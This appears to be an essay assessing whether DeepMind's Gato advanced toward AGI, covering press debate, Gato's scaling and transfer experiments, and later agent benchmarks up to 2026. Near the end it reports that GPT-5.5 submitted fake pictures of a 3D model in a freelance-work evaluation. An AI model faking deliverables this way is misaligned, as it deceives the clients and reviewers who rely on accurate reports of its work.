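He was much less critical in April 2025, when he reported on another argument from DeepMind. Ray (2025), in *AI has grown beyond human knowledge, says Google's DeepMind unit*, describes *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a paper by Silver and Richard Sutton, whom he had quoted three years earlier in support of Gato's approach. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI has relied too heavily on human data and that future agents should learn mainly from their own experience. Such an agent would act over months or years and take its rewards from measurable results. If a user wanted to get fitter, for example, the reward could depend on heart rate, sleep and steps walked.

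This is almost the opposite of how Gato learned. Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at a startup, Ineffable Intelligence, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026).

According to the headline of Ray's 2025 article, AI has already grown beyond human knowledge, but Silver and Sutton only predict that agents "will acquire superhuman capabilities". The article itself is more careful, and Ray includes their warning that people may have fewer chances to intervene when agents pursue long-term goals on their own. But he calls the two researchers "legends in the field" and quotes nobody who disagrees with them, even though LeCun had told him in 2022 why he objected to Silver's approach. Ray mentions AGI only near the end, where he says the researchers allude to its arrival. He doesn't say whether he still thinks it is a long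 way off.

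## Whether Gato was a step toward AGI

The argument about Gato and AGI began the day before Ray's article appeared, and he took no part in it. *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI*, published by the technology news site The Next Web on 13 May 2022, praised Gato as perhaps the most impressive program of its kind but called the idea behind it a dead end for AGI.

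On 14 May, Nando de Freitas, who had overseen the Gato project from the beginning, wrote in a Twitter thread, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He was responding to an unnamed "opinion article", which The Next Web identified as its own. Ray's article came out the same day, but it mentions neither the thread nor AGI, so it was not a rebuttal.

### The positions in 2022

De Freitas meant more by "scale" than size. His list of remaining problems included safety, efficiency, faster output, better memory, more kinds of data and "INNOVATIVE DATA". He thought solving them would deliver AGI, and that "philosophy about symbols" was unnecessary because large networks could already create and use symbols. He labelled all this his opinion.

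The best case for his view is that Gato's main weaknesses had known causes. It was small so that it could run fast enough to control a robot arm, and its context window was short because transformers need much more computation for long sequences. Engineers were already working on both problems. The same training procedure had worked for chat, photographs and joint movements, so no kind of task obviously required a new theory. Reed and colleagues end their paper with a milder version of this claim, that scaling up and refining the approach can produce "a useful general-purpose agent".

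The Next Web's writer compared Gato to a games console that stores 600 games, rather than one game that people can play in 600 ways. The writer thought neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had solved the first problem on the way to AGI, building an AI that learns new things without training. The article quotes Mike Cook, of the research collective Knives and Paintbrushes, who warned that outsiders might assume Gato could make tea or easily learn another fifty tasks, when it couldn't.

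The console comparison is wrong about the network, because Gato used one set of weights for every task. It could still fairly describe what Gato could do, if learning one task didn't help it with the others.

Gary Marcus replied to de Freitas within a day or so in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He conceded that de Freitas wanted more than bigger models, but objected that almost nothing on de Freitas's list came from the study of human thought. His main evidence was that Gato and its contemporaries were unreliable. They combined brilliant results with errors that would send a parent to a neurologist if a child made them routinely, and he thought the kinds of error had not changed since critics described them in 1988. He also argued that a strategy that solves some problems will not necessarily solve the rest.

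Later that year, in Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, Marcus discussed three captions that Gato had produced for a photograph of a baseball pitcher. One was right, and the other two described players who weren't in the picture. He thought AI able to deal with unexpected obstacles was probably still decades away.

Not all DeepMind researchers agreed with de Freitas. Murray Shanahan wrote "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe", according to The Decoder, but saw little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation. When a reporter asked whether Gato was heading toward AGI, two of de Freitas's co-authors, Jackie Kay and Scott Reed, declined to make a prediction. Kay compared such forecasts to predicting the stock market, and Reed said "hopefully we get there someday." MIT Technology Review published their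 answers on 23 May in *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model misses what's actually cool about it*, which also quoted Jacob Andreas of MIT as saying that AI was still "quite far" from adapting meaningfully to tasks unlike those in its training.

In a guest article for VentureBeat, Gary Grossman of the public relations firm Edelman responded to Ray's article without naming it. He quoted "one observer" who had called Gato a program that does "a so-so job at a lot of things", a phrase from Ray's *DeepMind's 'Gato' is mediocre, so why did they build it?* Grossman replied that this "misses the point", because earlier AI had been good at a single purpose and Gato was built for many. Grossman's article probably dates from late May 2022 or soon after, since it repeats Andreas's argument.

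Grossman is right that poor scores don't make Gato any less broad, but Ray had not denied its breadth. Grossman also describes AGI as a system in which knowledge gained on one task is available for others. By that standard, whether Gato's tasks helped one another matters as well as how many there were.

### What three sizes of Gato can show

DeepMind trained networks of 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, the largest being Gato itself, and tested them on tasks from their training. To get one figure for each network, the researchers averaged its expert scores within each family of tasks, then averaged the families:

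average score = (1/D) Σ_d [(1/n_d) Σ_t expert score on task t]

Larger networks scored clearly higher than smaller ones after training on the same number of tokens, so scale did improve weak results, at least within the range of sizes tested.

The overall average gives each task family equal weight, so the single Sokoban task counts as much as all 254 DeepMind Lab tasks. With 16 families, an improvement of 16 points on Sokoban would raise the average by one point, while the same improvement on one DeepMind Lab task would raise it by about 0.004. The overall curve can therefore rise while performance on some tasks stays the same or gets worse.

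Extrapolating from three sizes is also hard. The largest network was 15 times the size of the smallest, whereas PaLM was more than 450 times the size of Gato. The Decoder describes the improvement as linear, but three points are too few to distinguish steady growth from growth that is about to level off. Every network was trained on the same number of tokens, so the largest used roughly 15 times as much computing power as the smallest. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a bigger network is the best use of a fixed amount of computing power.

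The main limitation for the AGI argument is that the networks had trained on all these tasks. A higher expert score means a network copies its specialists better. The scores are good evidence that a larger Gato would be less mediocre, which addresses Ray's complaint, but weak evidence about problems for which no specialist exists.

A second experiment gave De Freitas better support. The researchers fine-tuned all three networks to stack unfamiliar block shapes in simulation. The larger networks generally needed fewer demonstrations, and the smallest did clearly worse than the others, although the middle network overfitted when given a single demonstration and its performance dropped. The full-sized Gato matched the agent that had supplied the demonstrations after only 10 of them, and beat it after 100 or 1,000. That agent had not trained on the test shapes either, so it was a weaker benchmark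 than the paper's word "expert" suggests. Still, size helped Gato adapt as well as imitate, though only to new shapes in a task it already knew.

Marcus returned to the subject later in 2022, complaining that de Freitas had never replied to him. He argued that scaling is "an empirical observation, not a guaranteed, continued law of nature", and that it might fail because data or computing power runs short, or because some important abilities don't improve much with size. For the last possibility he cited a test of implied meaning, such as understanding that "I wore gloves" means no when the question is "Did you leave fingerprints?" The best model got 80.6% of such items right, and for most models size made little difference. The results for Gato's three sizes don't resolve this objection, because they show only an average over tasks for which DeepMind already had data.

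### Whether old tasks helped with new ones

The four tasks that DeepMind kept out of the training data are a more direct test of generality. To save computing power, the researchers used the 364-million-parameter design. They trained one network on all the remaining data, another only on tasks from the same family as the new one, and a third only on text and images. Then they fine-tuned each on a limited number of demonstrations, alongside a network with no earlier training. The results were mixed:

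| New task | Earlier training on everything | Same family only | Text and images only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swinging up a pole | Best | Second best | No benefit |
| Simulated assembly | Best, by a smaller margin | Second best | Harmful |
| Foraging for apples | No better than same family only | Close to the maximum score | Helpful |
| *Boxing* (Atari) | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |

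In the top two rows, the network with the broadest training beat one trained only on closely related tasks, which supports the idea of a generalist. Neither task involves images, and training on text and image data alone made no difference on one task and worsened performance on the other. The gain therefore probably came from other control tasks, not from captions or conversation.

Foraging was different, perhaps because DeepMind Lab's 3D scenes look somewhat like photographs, so earlier training on captioned images was useful. But training on DeepMind Lab alone was enough to approach the maximum reward of 19, so other data could add little.

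The untrained network seemed to do better than all the others on *Boxing*. Reed and colleagues suggest that the game looks too different from the rest of the data. Earlier research had also found transfer between Atari games difficult, because their images, controls and strategies vary widely.

The tests gave some evidence of transfer, since training on everything beat training on the same family in two of the four. But the benefit was largest where the old and new tasks were similar, and nothing in them suggests that Gato's 604 tasks had merged into a general ability to learn. De Freitas could reply that the network tested had less than a third of Gato's parameters and that transfer might grow with size. The block-stacking results give some support for this, though DeepMind didn't repeat the four tests with larger networks.

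The most impressive result came from giving the real robot arm a new task, stacking a blue block on a green one. The researchers used the set of shapes on which Gato had done worst in the ordinary test. They recorded 500 demonstrations by guiding the arm with a 3D mouse, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and fine-tuned Gato on these recordings and some simulated ones. Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. It usually moved toward the blue block and occasionally put it on the green one, but almost never completed a stable stack.

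Earlier training made a very large difference. But Gato had already learned from about 400,000 successful stacking attempts, real and simulated, most of which would have been useful whichever block went on top. The gap between 60% and 0.5% reflects the combined effect of all of Gato's training, so it doesn't show that Atari games or photographs contributed anything. A network trained only on stacking might have adapted just as well.

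The result also supports Marcus's position more than it first appears to. A person who can stack red on blue can stack blue on green as soon as somebody asks. Gato needed several hundred demonstrations to make the same switch, although it had seen the words "blue" and "green" many times in its text data. It didn't have a general rule for stacking that it could apply to different colours.

In early tests on new environments, Gato did not perform significantly better with a demonstration in its prompt than with no prompt at all, so The Next Web's writer was right that it needed further training to learn something new. Reed and colleagues blamed Gato's short context window, one of the problems de Freitas had listed. The writer's point was less convincing as a criticism of the whole field, since GPT-3 could already learn some simple text tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

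Another, more practical objection is that DeepMind had to train specialists before it could train Gato, so an engineer with a new task could skip Gato and fine-tune the closest specialist. That would often take fewer resources, and a fair test of Gato's usefulness would include the comparison. But a suitable specialist isn't always available. The BabyAI bot, for example, needed extra information to play, while a network trained on its recordings could play without it. Gato's text and photographs came from people, and no specialist could replace that data.

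### General systems since Gato

Google DeepMind has since changed its approach. In 2025 it introduced Gemini Robotics, which controls robots, and SIMA 2, which acts in video games. It built both by taking Gemini, a general model already trained on text, images and other data, and training it further to act. Gato had learned words and movements together from the beginning. The newer design depends on transfer from language and pictures to action, which was mostly missing from Gato's tests. Even great success with the newer design would therefore not prove that a larger Gato would have worked.

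Much of the evidence on general ability now comes from office and creative work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test made of real freelance projects, and the best agent completed 6 of 240 (2.5%) acceptably. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. US export controls interrupted that evaluation, so the figure is based on the 218 projects the testers finished, about 35 of which the model completed acceptably.

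The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. A professional typically needed 11.5 hours to complete one. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. This is a much harder test of breadth than Gato's, because a model can't pass by copying a specialist's recordings of the same project. It includes no physical work, so it doesn't test whether one system can both write well and control a robot arm well.

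These results support de Freitas on breadth. Large networks have become useful across a wide range of work without anyone first settling the philosophy of symbols. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a later version of the model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to write it in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. It is hard to think of a stricter test of handling symbols. Marcus could fairly point out that the checker is a conventional program built on explicit rules, and that he had always wanted to combine such programs with learning. But de Freitas had called symbols "tools in the world", and a network that uses a proof checker fits that description rather well.

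The results give less support to the slogan that only scale remained. The best score on the freelance projects rose partly because the testers improved the software around the models. They added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. They also allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. Systems like these differ from Gato in design, training and tools as well as size, and the scores don't isolate the effect of each change.

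Marcus has continued to argue that scaling would fail. In February 2025, Marcus (2025) wrote in Fortune that companies had invested about half a trillion dollars in a premise he considered unlikely to succeed. Around the end of that year, he claimed vindication in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*. His narrow claim that size alone would not be enough is compatible with everything that has happened since, because nobody has relied on size alone. His broader suggestion that the field needed a fundamental rethink looks much weaker after 2026.

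The Next Web's pessimism has held up less well. Its writer thought AGI might be decades or even centuries away, largely because AI could not learn without training. ARC-AGI-3 now tests how efficiently agents learn unfamiliar interactive environments, and DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 led it easily. A lead over other models doesn't mean that it learned as well as a person, but it did learn during the test, without the fine-tuning that Gato needed. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning AGI with very uneven abilities.

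Marcus's complaint about reliability has lasted better. 新智元 reports that in one of the freelance projects, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which reviewers could discover only by opening the 3D model itself. The research group Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own everyday work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found in October that the best models scored 65% on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.
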